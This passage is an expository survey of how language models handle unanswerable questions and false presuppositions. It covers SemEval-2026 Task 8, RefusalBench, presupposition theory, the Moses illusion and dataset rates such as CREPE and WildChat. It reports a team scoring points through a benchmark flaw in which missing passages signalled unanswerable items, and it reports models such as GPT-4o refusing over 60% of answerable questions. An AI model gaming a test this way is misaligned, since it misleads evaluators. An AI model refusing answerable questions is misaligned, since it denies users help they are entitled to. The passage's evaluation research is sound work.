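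SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, tested such systems in Task 8 of its 2026 edition. In one part, each of 507 items consisted of a conversation and reference passages, and the system had to answer the user's last question from the passages. RaguTeam, which won this part, reported how individual models scored on each type of item. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine similarity to a reference answer, an LLM judge's rating, and faithfulness to the passages.

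| Type of item | Number | Scores of individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 285 | 0.68–0.78 |
| Unanswerable | 97 | 0.24–0.79 |
| Underspecified | 78 | 0.32–0.57 |
| Partly answerable | 47 | 0.49–0.65 |

A flaw made the unanswerable items far easier than they should have been. The organisers' task page, IBM's *MTRAGEval*, said that teams would not be told which items were answerable. However, all 97 unanswerable items came without passages, while every other type came with some. Whenever the passages were missing, RaguTeam's system replaced its models' output with "I don't have an answer". This rule earned full marks on 97 of the 429 items that counted towards the ranking. By RaguTeam's own breakdown, these items contributed 0.23 of its overall score of 0.78.

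*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* acknowledges the shortcut and recommends adding irrelevant passages to such items, since a real search nearly always returns something. It also argues that the team's method, which takes the best of seven models' answers, did not depend on the shortcut, because it beat the best single model on the answerable items too. Its score on those items was only slightly higher, at 0.785 compared with 0.782.

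Some models failed to abstain even with nothing to read. When RaguTeam ran three of its models on the 97 items without the automatic reply, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79% of them, Meno-Lite-0.1 on 54% and Qwen2.5-32B on 24%. Qwen was more than four times the size of Meno-Lite, which RaguTeam had trained to work from supplied documents. *MTRAG-UN*, by the competition's organisers, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models now often abstain on unanswerable questions, whereas every model in an earlier study did badly on them. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a question counted as unanswerable if the annotator found no relevant passages, and the models were given only relevant passages, so they had nothing to read for these questions.

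The wording of the instructions also matters. RaguTeam had Gemini write a set of instructions, then criticise and revise them. The revised version encouraged giving the most helpful answer possible, and offering partial information instead of refusing. On 96 development items, it lowered the score from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the model abstained less on unanswerable questions.

Other teams also found it hard to decide when to answer. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) attributes its team's rankings, 23rd out of 26 and 20th out of 29, mainly to the system's lack of special handling for unanswerable questions. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), came first in the part of the competition that tested search alone. But they conclude that in the full task, where a system has to find its own passages, the main obstacle was judging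 whether a question was answerable rather than finding the relevant text.

Underspecified items were the hardest for nearly every model. One user asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended, but the passages covered several seasons. RaguTeam's system listed the dates for each, while the reference answer was to ask which season the user meant. Both replies are reasonable, so the score is low partly because the test favours asking over listing. In other cases the model guessed. When a user asked whether "this outpatient clinic" in Minneapolis offers mental health services to veterans, the system answered about one clinic, although the passages described more than one. Qwen3-235B did best on these items, scoring 0.57, which RaguTeam attributes to its greater tendency to ask for clarification. The organisers left underspecified items out of the ranking, so teams had little incentive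 to improve on them.

### Refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench*, presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, is a harder test because its questions come with passages. The researchers started with 100 single-passage questions, all of which the leading models in the study could answer, and 100 questions with several documents. Language models then introduced defects, such as a deleted fact or a second figure that contradicts the first, to produce about 1,500 single-passage items and about 1,500 multi-document items. The model should still answer when the mildest changes leave the question answerable. For the remaining items, it should give the refusal code that matches the defect.

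By that standard, the best model on single passages was Claude 4 Sonnet, with the right code for 73.0% of the questions it should have declined. With several documents it managed only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 47.4%. These figures combine two kinds of failure, since a model can answer when it should decline, or decline for the wrong reason. The study's averages across models separate them:

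| Defect | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: right reason | Several documents: answered anyway | Several documents: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
| Opinion or prediction | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

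Models nearly always noticed that a fact was missing from a single passage, but when it was missing from several documents, they answered anyway more than half the time. A longer text contains more plausible wrong answers, and the researchers saw irrelevant documents distract models from relevant ones, as when a sports article about a "charging foul" interfered with a question about credit charges.

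The low figures for the wrong level of detail are less worrying than they look, at least for single passages. In the study's example, a question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries. Models usually reported such cases as missing information. The study gives no credit for that response, but it is a good one to give a user.

Models also declined too often. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have declined, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (a correlation of −0.78), and a similar trade-off occurs when developers move the threshold on a no-answer score. Larger models were not reliably better. Among the Qwen models, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between the 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter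 versions, but at every size they gave the right reason for declining less than 17% of the time. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason at greater length before answering improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

The study's example of a sound question shows how easily a question can be mislabeled. The question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the expected answer is 1611. But the passage says that the company gained a foothold there in that year, which is not the same as taking control. A SQuAD 2.0 crowdworker could have submitted the same question and passage as an unanswerable example, with "1611" as the plausible wrong answer.

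## What a question takes for granted

The question about the East India Company takes for granted that the company took control of India, which it eventually did. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" takes for granted that a linguist invented it, which is false. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) report in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that in January 2021 Google answered this question with "Thomas Edison", who was not a linguist.

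### Definition and tests

A presupposition of a question is a proposition that must be true for any direct answer to be true. A direct answer supplies what the question word asks for, such as a date for "when" or a name for "who". For example, "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" presupposes that she discovered uranium. Martin Klaproth discovered it in 1789, so any date given as an answer is wrong.

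Statements have presuppositions too, and the standard tests are easiest to follow with one. "Anna has stopped smoking" implies that she used to smoke and that she doesn't smoke now. The negation, "Anna hasn't stopped smoking", still implies that she used to smoke, but not that she has quit. The same goes for "Has Anna stopped smoking?", "Perhaps Anna has stopped smoking" and "If Anna has stopped smoking, her cough will clear up." Because the implication that she used to smoke survives these changes, it is a presupposition. Linguists call this survival "projection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recommends trying several such changes, because one alone can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't.

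A second test is whether a listener could naturally object with "Hey, wait a minute." A 2016 handout from the EGG School, a linguistics summer school, credits the test to the linguist Kai von Fintel. After "John stopped smoking", a listener can reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that John used to smoke." It would be odd to object in the same way to the news that he has stopped, since that was the point of telling them.

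The negation test needs care with questions that begin with "which", "who" or "when". "Which linguist did not invent the lightbulb?" still presupposes that the lightbulb exists, but no longer that some linguist invented it. Kim and colleagues note that the presupposition from the question word is an exception to projection. The definition's test still works for it, because any answer that names a linguist in response to the question without the negation requires that a linguist invented the lightbulb.

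### Triggers, and one question taken apart

Many presuppositions come from particular words or constructions, which linguists call triggers. These are some common ones:

| Trigger | Question | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| "The" with a description | Is the king of France bald? | France has one king |
| "Who" | Who broke the window? | Somebody broke it |
| "When did" | When did Marie Curie discover uranium? | She discovered uranium |
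| "Why" | Why do penguins live at the North Pole? | Penguins live there |
| "Stop" | Have you stopped smoking? | You used to smoke |
| "Again" | Will Anna run for mayor again? | She has run before |
| "Know", "discover", "realize" | Does Tom know that the shop has closed? | The shop has closed |
| Possessive | What do the colours on Ecuador's flag mean? | Ecuador has a flag |
| "Before", "after", "while" | Where did she work before she left Paris? | She left Paris |

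A few triggers account for most cases in practice. In a sample of real Google search questions without answers, Kim and colleagues found 30 whose presuppositions the accompanying Wikipedia page did not support. Question words triggered 19 of these presuppositions, "the" triggered 10, and a verb like "discover" triggered one.

To extract the presuppositions of "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", a reader can work through its triggers in order:

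1. Replace "which linguist" with "some linguist". This gives "Some linguist invented the lightbulb", which is false.
2. Note that "linguist" is singular. Someone who thought several linguists had worked together would have written "which linguists", so the question also presupposes that exactly one did it. This is false too.
3. Turn to "the lightbulb". The phrase presupposes that there is such a thing, and that the context settles which thing the speaker means (here a type of lamp and not the bulb in the hall). Both are true.
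4. Draw out what the first result requires. If some linguist invented the lightbulb, then linguists exist and somebody invented the lightbulb. These are also true, at least if "invented" is loose enough to cover the work of several people.

The question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" wrongly assumes that a linguist invented it. The user probably wants the answer to "Who invented the lightbulb?", which has no such false premise. A good reply would say that no linguist did and that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan each developed a practical bulb around 1880.

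### "Never", or no answer at all

Philosophers have long disagreed about what follows when a presupposition is false. Their standard example is "The king of France is bald." In 1905 Bertrand Russell analysed it as claiming that France has exactly one king and that he is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole statement is false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the speaker does not assert that a king exists. He argued that a listener who objects "There is no king of France" is pointing out that the question of the statement's truth "simply does not arise", rather than calling the statement false (recounted in Simons, 2010, *Presupposing*). For Strawson, the statement is neither true nor false.

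The two views differ on a question such as "How often does the king of France visit London?" On Russell's view, "Never" is correct if it means that no such king visits London, but false if it means that there is a king who never visits. On Strawson's view, "Never" fails in the same way as "twice a year", since both are about a man who doesn't exist. The question therefore has no direct answer, and the only proper reply is that France has no king.

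Strawson later softened his position. In 1964 he considered "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" and found it natural to call that false. He explained that this sentence is about the exhibition, whereas "The king of France is bald" is about the king. On this account, a false presupposition stops people from judging a statement true or false only when it affects the topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Fintel holds that both sentences presuppose that there is a king of France, and that only people's judgements of truth vary.

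Whether Russell or Strawson is right makes little difference to someone writing a reply, because "France has no king" is true on either view and tells the user more than "never". The dispute matters more for scoring. An answer key based on Russell's view would give full marks for "never" or "none", while one based on Strawson's would accept only a correction. The definition above follows Strawson's view, since it works only if "none" doesn't count as a direct answer. If "none" did count, it would be a true answer to the lightbulb question, and the question would not presuppose that a linguist invented the lightbulb.

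### Why people let presuppositions pass

In the 1970s Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from sentences to the people who use them. On his account, the common ground of a conversation is what all the participants accept and believe the others accept, and to presuppose something is to treat it as part of that common ground. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, for whatever reason, so people can accept something for the sake of argument without believing it.

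Speakers often presuppose things that their listeners did not know. Simons gives the example of someone who arrives late at a meeting and says, "Sorry I'm late, my car wouldn't start." Some colleagues may not have known that the speaker had a car, but they don't object, and from then on everyone takes it for granted that the speaker has one. David Lewis named this process accommodation in 1979. He saw it as a repair to the common ground, while Stalnaker argued that it is not really different from any other way the common ground changes.

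Accommodation is usually cooperative because speakers tend to know the facts they presuppose, especially about their own lives, and stopping to establish each one would be tedious. "Sorry I'm late, I have a car and it wouldn't start" sounds strange because it separately announces something nobody would dispute. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that accommodation works only if the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. If the speaker had blamed a helicopter, a colleague might well have asked whether they really had one.

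Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject differs from the colleague who was late, because the person answering is likely to know more than the asker. If the answerer accommodates a false presupposition, the asker may take the lack of objection as confirmation. People do sometimes object in such cases. Hobbs and Robinson (1979), in *Why Ask?*, studied conversations between people working on practical tasks and found that denying a presupposition was one of three kinds of indirect answer.

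### Kaplan's database program

Early programs that answered questions from databases accepted whatever a question took for granted. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), Kaplan imagined a user who asks which students failed a course called CIS500 in the spring of 1977. The program returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed, and gets "No", and how many people passed, and gets "Zero". Only by asking a fourth question, whether the university offered the course that term, does the user learn that it didn't. Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling, since the first three replies were correct but left out the fact the user needed.

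Kaplan's rule for when to correct a user covers more than presuppositions. He argued that in a cooperative conversation, people ask a question only if, as far as they know, more than one direct answer could be correct. Someone who asks "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" must think Sandy might have taken them, because otherwise they would already know that the answer was no. Kaplan called a proposition a presumption if all but one of the direct answers require it to be true. That Sandy took the prelims is a presumption, because "no" is the only direct answer that doesn't require it. A false presumption leaves one correct direct answer, which is likely to mislead, whereas a false presupposition leaves none. If "none" counts as a direct answer to the lightbulb question, the claim that a linguist invented the lightbulb is a presumption, and Kaplan's advice is still to correct it.

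Kaplan's program CO-OP put this into practice with very little knowledge of the world. Given "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it represents the question as four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. It then searches the database for combinations that satisfy all the links. If it finds none, it searches separately for each of the question's nine connected parts, from "students" alone to "Fs in Linguistics courses". If the database has courses but none in linguistics, the search for linguistics courses finds nothing, and CO-OP replies, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." That reply also answers the original question, because no student can get an F in a course that doesn't exist.

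The method works with different databases because it relies on the structure of the question. For the same reason, it can't detect assumptions that depend on further knowledge. Kaplan's example, "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?", presumes that hard liquor was available, but a program can infer this only if it has information about what goes into a Bloody Mary. CO-OP looks for a false presumption only after a query returns an empty result. Kaplan published a longer account of this work in 1982, in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System*.

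### False, unverifiable, contested or unlikely

A presupposition is false if the facts contradict it, and unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. When a database lists no linguistics courses, "I don't know of any linguistics courses" is a more cautious reply than "There are no linguistics courses", and it makes sense because the database may be incomplete. Kim and colleagues checked presuppositions against a single Wikipedia page, so they tested whether each one was verifiable. When a user asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, they suggested replying that "we could not verify" that anyone sells them. Another user asked for the stock symbol for Mars candy. Mars is privately owned and has no symbol, but articles rarely list the things a company lacks, so a false presupposition can be merely unverifiable from the page.

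The difference between unverifiable and false presuppositions matters because most unverifiable ones may be true. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) instead judges questions against world knowledge, and reports that by this standard most presuppositions in the collection Kim and colleagues used are not false. A system that denied everything it could not verify would often contradict users who were right.

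The question "Why does moderate drinking protect the heart?" has a contested presupposition. In many studies, moderate drinkers have had less heart disease than non-drinkers, but researchers disagree about whether alcohol is the cause. To be accurate, the reply should describe this disagreement rather than accept or deny the benefit.

A question that presupposes something unlikely is still sound if the presupposition is true. Few people win a lottery twice, but a user who asks how to declare a second win knows better than the assistant whether it happened, so the assistant should help. If the unlikely claim concerns public facts, the assistant can check it. For example, the question "How far apart were the two houses in Wethersfield, Connecticut, that meteorites hit?" has a true presupposition, although it sounds like a trick question. Meteorites hit houses there in 1971 and 1982.

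### Beliefs that the user states

Users also state false beliefs outright, as in "The sun goes round the earth. How long does it take?" The first sentence asserts the belief, so "No, it doesn't" is a natural reply. The second presupposes the same belief, because "it" and "take" make sense only if the sun makes the journey. One way to tell an assertion from a presupposition is to remove the statement and check whether the rest of the message still has a direct answer, which it doesn't in this example.

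One of the questions that Yu and colleagues collected from a Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations, was why saunas don't cause serious burns if water "has to be 100 to become steam". Without the "if" clause, the question is sound, since people in saunas don't usually get badly burned. Yu and colleagues still count it as having a false presupposition, of a type they call false clauses. However the question is classified, a reply should correct the false belief about steam, because that belief is why the user is puzzled.

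Some of their other examples contain no trigger for the mistaken belief. One user asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking their hands. The most popular reply was that the blocks are weak and martial artists hit them at their weakest points. The researchers recorded "the blocks are strong" as a false presupposition. It isn't a presupposition by the strict definition, because "the blocks are weak" is a true and direct answer to the question. It is closer to one of Kaplan's presumptions, since a user who knew that the blocks were weak would have had little reason to ask. Yu and colleagues define presuppositions broadly, based on what a speaker would expect others to accept, and acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about whether a user has made such an assumption.

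### Hard cases

Fiction is the easiest of these cases to settle. "Who shares rooms with Sherlock Holmes?" presupposes that Holmes exists. He doesn't, but the user and the assistant both accept the stories as background, in Stalnaker's sense of "accept", so "Dr Watson" is correct. The assistant should check the question's presuppositions against the stories. If the user asks which college holds Holmes's private papers, the background has probably shifted to the real world, and the assistant should correct the premise.

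A joke works in much the same way. Nobody who asks why the chicken crossed the road is mistaken about a chicken.

A hypothetical question, like the earlier one about the US losing the Independence War, doesn't take for granted what it supposes, but its "if" can presuppose the opposite. "If leopards had wings, would they fly faster than birds?" suggests that leopards have no wings, and Kim and colleagues list this kind of "if" as a presupposition trigger. "What would have happened if Germany had lost the First World War?" therefore falsely presupposes that Germany won.

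A loosely worded premise should be judged by what the user ordinarily means, even if an expert would choose different words. One Reddit user asked how light can bounce off objects when it has no mass. Yu and colleagues recorded "Light bounces off objects" as a false presupposition because a popular reply explained that atoms absorb the light. That label seems too strict, since "bounce" is an everyday word for reflection and light does reflect off objects. A reply that only corrected the verb would not explain how something without mass can be reflected, which is what the user wanted to know.

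A false detail may also leave the answer unchanged. "In what year did the German physicist Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?" gets her nationality wrong, but the description still identifies the right woman, and the year is 1903. A good reply gives the year and adds that she was born in Poland and became French. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent* reports that cooperative replies in transcripts of natural conversation typically do several things at once, such as answering a question and identifying a misconception.

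### The Moses illusion

People miss false assumptions too, even when they know the facts. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people who know that the ark was Noah's usually answer "two". Strictly, "zero" is a correct answer, so the question's error is a false presumption in Kaplan's sense. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published the first experiments on this effect in 1981, and all three included a check that participants knew the correct facts. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates their results along with those of later studies.

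| Experiment | Task | Average rate of missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer questions on a computer, each shown for five seconds | 52.3% |
| 2 | Judge the same content as true or false statements in a booklet | 26.5% |
| 3 | Answer questions in a booklet: original wrong names | 35.8% |
| 3 | Wrong names chosen for similar meaning | 33.2% |
| 3 | Wrong names chosen for similar sound | 13.5% |

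The first experiment used only four such questions, so the 52.3% figure is a poor guide to how often people miss errors in general. Averages also hide large differences between questions. The four names chosen for their similar sound produced rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%. Büttner considers some of the choices strange.

Later studies in the table clarify what makes an error easy to miss. In a Dutch experiment from 1990, people missed 29% of errors when the wrong word was closely related in meaning to the right one and 16% when it was less closely related. Emphasis also matters, much as Strawson's remarks about topic would suggest. Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo tested French statements that began with "It was". People missed 9.2% of errors when that phrase contained the wrong word, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and 34.1% when it contained another part of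 the sentence.

Studying the relevant facts just before the questions did not help much. Participants in Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit's study missed 31% of errors with this preparation and 35% without it. Instructions helped more: in another group's study, people who judged whether each question was accurately worded missed 32.9% of errors under balanced instructions and 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy. Hsu and Kaiser, in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, summarize a common explanation, that people rely more on a general picture of the situation than on the words in front of them.

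In 1993, Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford found that people were less likely to notice an error when it was in what a word took for granted. They described a crash and asked participants where to bury the survivors. About 60% noticed the problem. When the question was about burying "the injured" or "the wounded", words that only presuppose that the people are alive, 17.5% noticed.

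## False presuppositions in questions people really ask

Psychologists wrote the question about Moses and the Ark to trick people, and researchers have written many like it to test language models. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) describes a collection whose annotators received 29 starting examples, including "How does a cat use a computer?" and "What color is the sun's eye?" Hardly anyone asks such questions to learn the answer. But a Reddit user sincerely asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants don't store current, because the grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment.

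The wording of the cat question shows that something is wrong with it, while the power-plant question reads like a sound one. Trick questions also usually concern something familiar, whereas sincere ones concern something the asker doesn't understand. Finally, a test can include as many false-presupposition questions as its author wants, but in real use they are outnumbered by sound questions, which a model should simply answer.

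Unanswerable questions in general seem harder to spot when nobody wrote them to be unanswerable. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, checked how often leading systems could tell whether a text answered a question. Accuracy was 94.1% on SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions on purpose, and 82.5% on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches. Part of that gap must come from text length, since SQuAD 2.0 supplies one paragraph and Natural Questions supplies a whole Wikipedia page, with 131 paragraphs on average.

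### Google searches

The best-known estimate for Natural Questions, from Kim and colleagues, is that 21% of its unanswerable questions lack an answer because of an unverifiable presupposition. They sampled 100 questions that begin with a word like "who" or "when" and that all five of the collection's annotators had found unanswerable from the page. Two of the researchers labelled each question, and both attributed the missing answer to an unverifiable presupposition in 30 cases. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.586, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Questions of this form make up about 69% of the collection, so the researchers multiplied 30% by 0.69 to get 21%, which assumes that no other form of question has this problem.

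The 21% is therefore a share of unanswerable questions. Since about half of the collection is unanswerable, the share of all questions is closer to 11%. That figure is rough because the sample excluded questions on which the five annotators disagreed. The same analysis also gives a separate 21% for questions where pointing out a failed presupposition would only partly explain the problem, such as "What kind of vw jetta do i have".

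Asai and Choi looked at 450 unanswerable questions from the same collection and found a false premise in only 3%. One searcher asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did, because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009. Far more were too vague or badly formed (38%), or asked for a fact that was available somewhere other than the page (25%).

The gap between 30% and 3% is largely because Asai and Choi searched the web before deciding, instead of relying on one Wikipedia page. They also gave each question a single label, so a question that was both vague and mistaken was counted under only one label. Yu and colleagues, using their own definition, put the share of all Natural Questions with a false presupposition below 5%, and suspect that heavy filtering of the original searches kept it low.

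### Reddit questions and their corrections

Yu and colleagues built CREPE, the largest of these collections, from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". They wanted mistakes that people make unprompted, but these are difficult to label because an annotator would have to search the web for evidence against every premise and then guess whether the asker really held it. They instead used the forum's most upvoted reply to each question. Such replies often come from people who know the subject, and the votes suggest that other readers thought any correction was apt.

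They kept only posts with enough upvotes and no offensive words. Thirty paid workers who had passed a 20-question test then read the questions with their top replies. Two workers independently judged each question, throwing it out if it was subjective, uninformative or too personal, and deciding whether the reply identified a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote the presupposition and a correction as short statements. Other workers settled disagreements.

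The replies usually make the mistake easy to find. In a sample of 50, 68% contained a signal such as a negation or "actually", mostly in the first sentence. The answer about power plants begins, "It's not being stored at all."

By this method, 751 of the 3,004 test questions (25.0%) had a false presupposition, as did 26.0% of all 8,466 labelled questions. An earlier study of the same forum found 10%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to their decision to include replies that reject only part of what the asker assumed.

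The sample of 50 also shows what kinds of mistakes people make. The power-plant question is of the most common type (30%), in which the asker is wrong about what something does. Another user asked, "If there's an equal and opposite reaction for everything, how does any action happen?" The asker has misapplied a correct law, because the two forces act on different objects and can't cancel out. Mistaken connections like this account for 22%. A third user wanted to know what fills the 70 gigabytes missing from a one-terabyte disk that shows only about 930. Nothing is missing, because manufacturers count in thousands and many computers count in multiples of 1,024. Questions like this one, which presuppose something that doesn't exist, make up only 6% of the sample.

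This mix differs from the one Kim and colleagues found, where nearly every failure came from a question word or "the". CREPE's false presuppositions are mostly misunderstandings of how the world works. Another 22% of the sample are "false properties", like the strong cement blocks in the question about martial artists. The strict definition would often exclude these, and without any of them, CREPE's overall rate of false presuppositions would fall from 26% to about 20%.

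Relying on replies also introduces errors. If the top reply doesn't point out a false premise, the question counts as having none. Popular replies can be inaccurate too, like the one about the disk, which gives 0.93 tebibytes when the correct figure is 0.91.

### The first systems on CREPE

CREPE sets two tasks. In the first, a system must detect whether a question has a false presupposition. In the second, it is given a question that has one and must write out both the presupposition and a correction. Each task has an easier version in which the system is also given the top reply.

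The detection score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for the two labels. A program that always chooses "no false presupposition" would be right about 75% of the time but score 42.9, because its F1 for the other label is zero.

| Detection on CREPE | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "no false presupposition" | 42.9 |
| System with the question alone | 66.9 |
| System with the question and retrieved Wikipedia passages | 66.3 |
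| The same system, trained on extra machine-labelled questions | 67.1 |
| Person with web search | 70.9 |
| System with the question and the top reply | 75.6 |
| Person with the top reply | 85.1 |

These systems date from 2022 and are far behind current models, but two of the comparisons are still informative about the questions. Giving the systems Wikipedia passages along with the question didn't improve their results, mainly because the search seldom found text that addressed the premise. An encyclopedia article on power plants, for example, is unlikely to mention that they don't store current. A person who could search the web but not see the reply did only slightly better than the systems. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the person's errors. About a third were due to ambiguity, either in the wording or in whether the asker had made the assumption at all, and in 23% of cases websites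 contradicted one another.

Writing corrections was even harder. On a scale from 0 to 3, human raters gave the annotators' corrections an average of 2.7. The best system scored 1.9 when given the reply, and no system scored more than 0.6 without it.

### A balanced test and a sample of chats

(QA)², a second collection of search queries, is useful for testing models but not for estimating how common false presuppositions are. Najoung Kim and three colleagues published it in 2023. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes the questions as real queries and uses a version with 299 that contain false presuppositions and 299 that don't. That even split can only reflect how the researchers chose the questions. One query is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", although the ship was built in Belfast and only sailed from Southampton.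 Search queries are so terse that this could be a false presupposition or just a guess that the searcher wanted to check.

To get a more realistic rate, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 user messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. One researcher labeled 100 of them, skipping any that were not really questions, were not in English, or could not be decided, for example because they needed specialist knowledge. Two other people each checked half of the labels. About 13% of the 100 questions had a false presupposition.

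With 13 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%. That range accounts only for sampling error, and the labels are also uncertain. The first and second annotators agreed on 85% of the questions and disagreed on 15, more than the 13 counted as false. Two people who each marked 13% of the questions at random would agree 77% of the time. Skipping the undecidable messages probably lowered the rate, since askers are most likely to be wrong about specialist subjects and annotators are least likely to notice those errors.

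### Whether the rates really differ

| Source | Questions sampled | What counted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 100 unanswerable Google searches with a question word | Unverifiable from one page | 30% | 22–40% |
| Asai and Choi | 450 unanswerable Google searches | False after a web search | 3% | 2–5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3,004 filtered Reddit questions | Corrected in the top reply | 25% | 23–27% |
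| Wang and colleagues | 100 English questions to an assistant | Annotators' judgement | 13% | 8–21% |

Wang and colleagues contrast their 13% with 21% for Natural Questions and 25% for CREPE, but the 13% and 21% aren't comparable because their denominators differ. Among all Natural Questions, roughly 11% have unverifiable presuppositions and under 5% have false ones, so the assistant's users may have made false assumptions more often than Google's users.

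The gap between WildChat and CREPE is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Reddit users are more often mistaken. People go to "Explain Like I'm Five" with things that puzzle them, and false beliefs are a common cause of puzzlement. The definition of a false presupposition matters at least as much, since the earlier study found a rate of 10% for the same forum, which is well within WildChat's interval.

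The uncertainty matters because corrections, like abstentions, are less often justified when the defect is rarer. If a model corrects 90% of false presuppositions but also wrongly corrects 10% of sound questions, 75% of its corrections are justified at CREPE's rate, 57% at a rate of 13%, and 44% at 8%, the bottom of WildChat's interval. Wang and colleagues use the 13% rate to weight the results of a comparison of correction methods.

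### Specialist subjects and other languages

Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, where lay users know less. The rate in law is unknown. In medicine, the closest thing to an estimate comes from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to compare each patient's question with the clinician's answer. From 33,090 exchanges, they kept 1,103 in which the clinician redirected the question to correct a misconception. In one illustration, a patient who has found a small bump under one arm asks about the best treatments for lymphoma.

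Those 1,103 exchanges are 3.3% of the total, but the true rate of redirection is probably higher. The researchers dropped exchanges that depended on missing context, and a physician who reviewed 60 of the unflagged exchanges found one redirection. If that rate held for all the unflagged exchanges, GPT-5 would have missed about 530 more, and a sample of 60 can't rule out several times that number. Redirections also differ from false presuppositions, because Sambara and colleagues include patients who wanted a prognosis that nobody could give, and a clinician may leave a harmless mistake uncorrected.

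*Pregnant Questions* (Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) drew 2,727 assumptions and implications from 500 questions about pregnancy and infant care. That is more than five per question, which leaves many chances for a mistake, but the total includes true assumptions as well as false ones. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) uses questions that a language model generated from common myths and that physicians checked, so its mix of questions doesn't show how often patients hold those myths.

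Experts also ask questions with false presuppositions. Yu and colleagues examined 48 unanswerable questions that language-processing researchers had asked about papers in their own field, and 25% contained a false presupposition. One asked how many annotators had taken part in a study that used no annotators. As with Natural Questions, the percentage is of unanswerable questions, not all questions, and because the sample is small, the confidence interval is wide, from 15% to 39%.

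The evidence for languages other than English is a by-product of Asai and Choi's work on TyDi QA, a dataset of questions written in 11 languages by native speakers. They found false premises in 3 of 50 unanswerable questions in Bengali, 4 of 100 in Japanese, and none of the 100 in Korean, 50 in Russian or 50 in Telugu. These differences could easily be due to chance, since finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

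### Assistants and search engines

It is also unclear whether people ask assistants questions differently from how they search. WildChat is a poor sample of assistant users. Its users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026), and heavy users dominate the dataset compared with a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026).

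People also use different assistants for different purposes. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of an assistant on WhatsApp, found that over 90% of queries were information-seeking questions. *WildClaims* (2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 3,000 WildChat conversations, and many of the conversations with claims worth checking were about tasks such as creative writing or editing. A request for an essay on how Marie Curie discovered uranium contains the same false presupposition as a question about when she discovered it, but a sample of messages that end in a question mark would miss the request.

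## Whether models correct false presuppositions

Early large models usually didn't correct false presuppositions, even obvious ones. *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the paper on the FalseQA dataset, reports a pilot in which five models from 2022 or earlier were asked "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger, Bloom that they are smaller, and Jurassic-1 that they are the same size. OPT and MACAW answered only "Yes". When asked separately whether tigers lay eggs, four of the five models said no. (The paper's text reports that all the models passed this check, but its table shows MACAW answering "Yes" again.) The models also picked a favourite "Chinese classic" from Faustus and Hamlet, but denied that either was Chinese when asked directly. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it, because questions with false premises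 are rare in their training text.

That finding is out of date. The pilot was small, and according to a footnote in the same paper, ChatGPT, then newly released, already handled such questions well. More recent tests use false premises that are harder to spot, and current models still fail to correct many of them.

### How firmly the user states the belief

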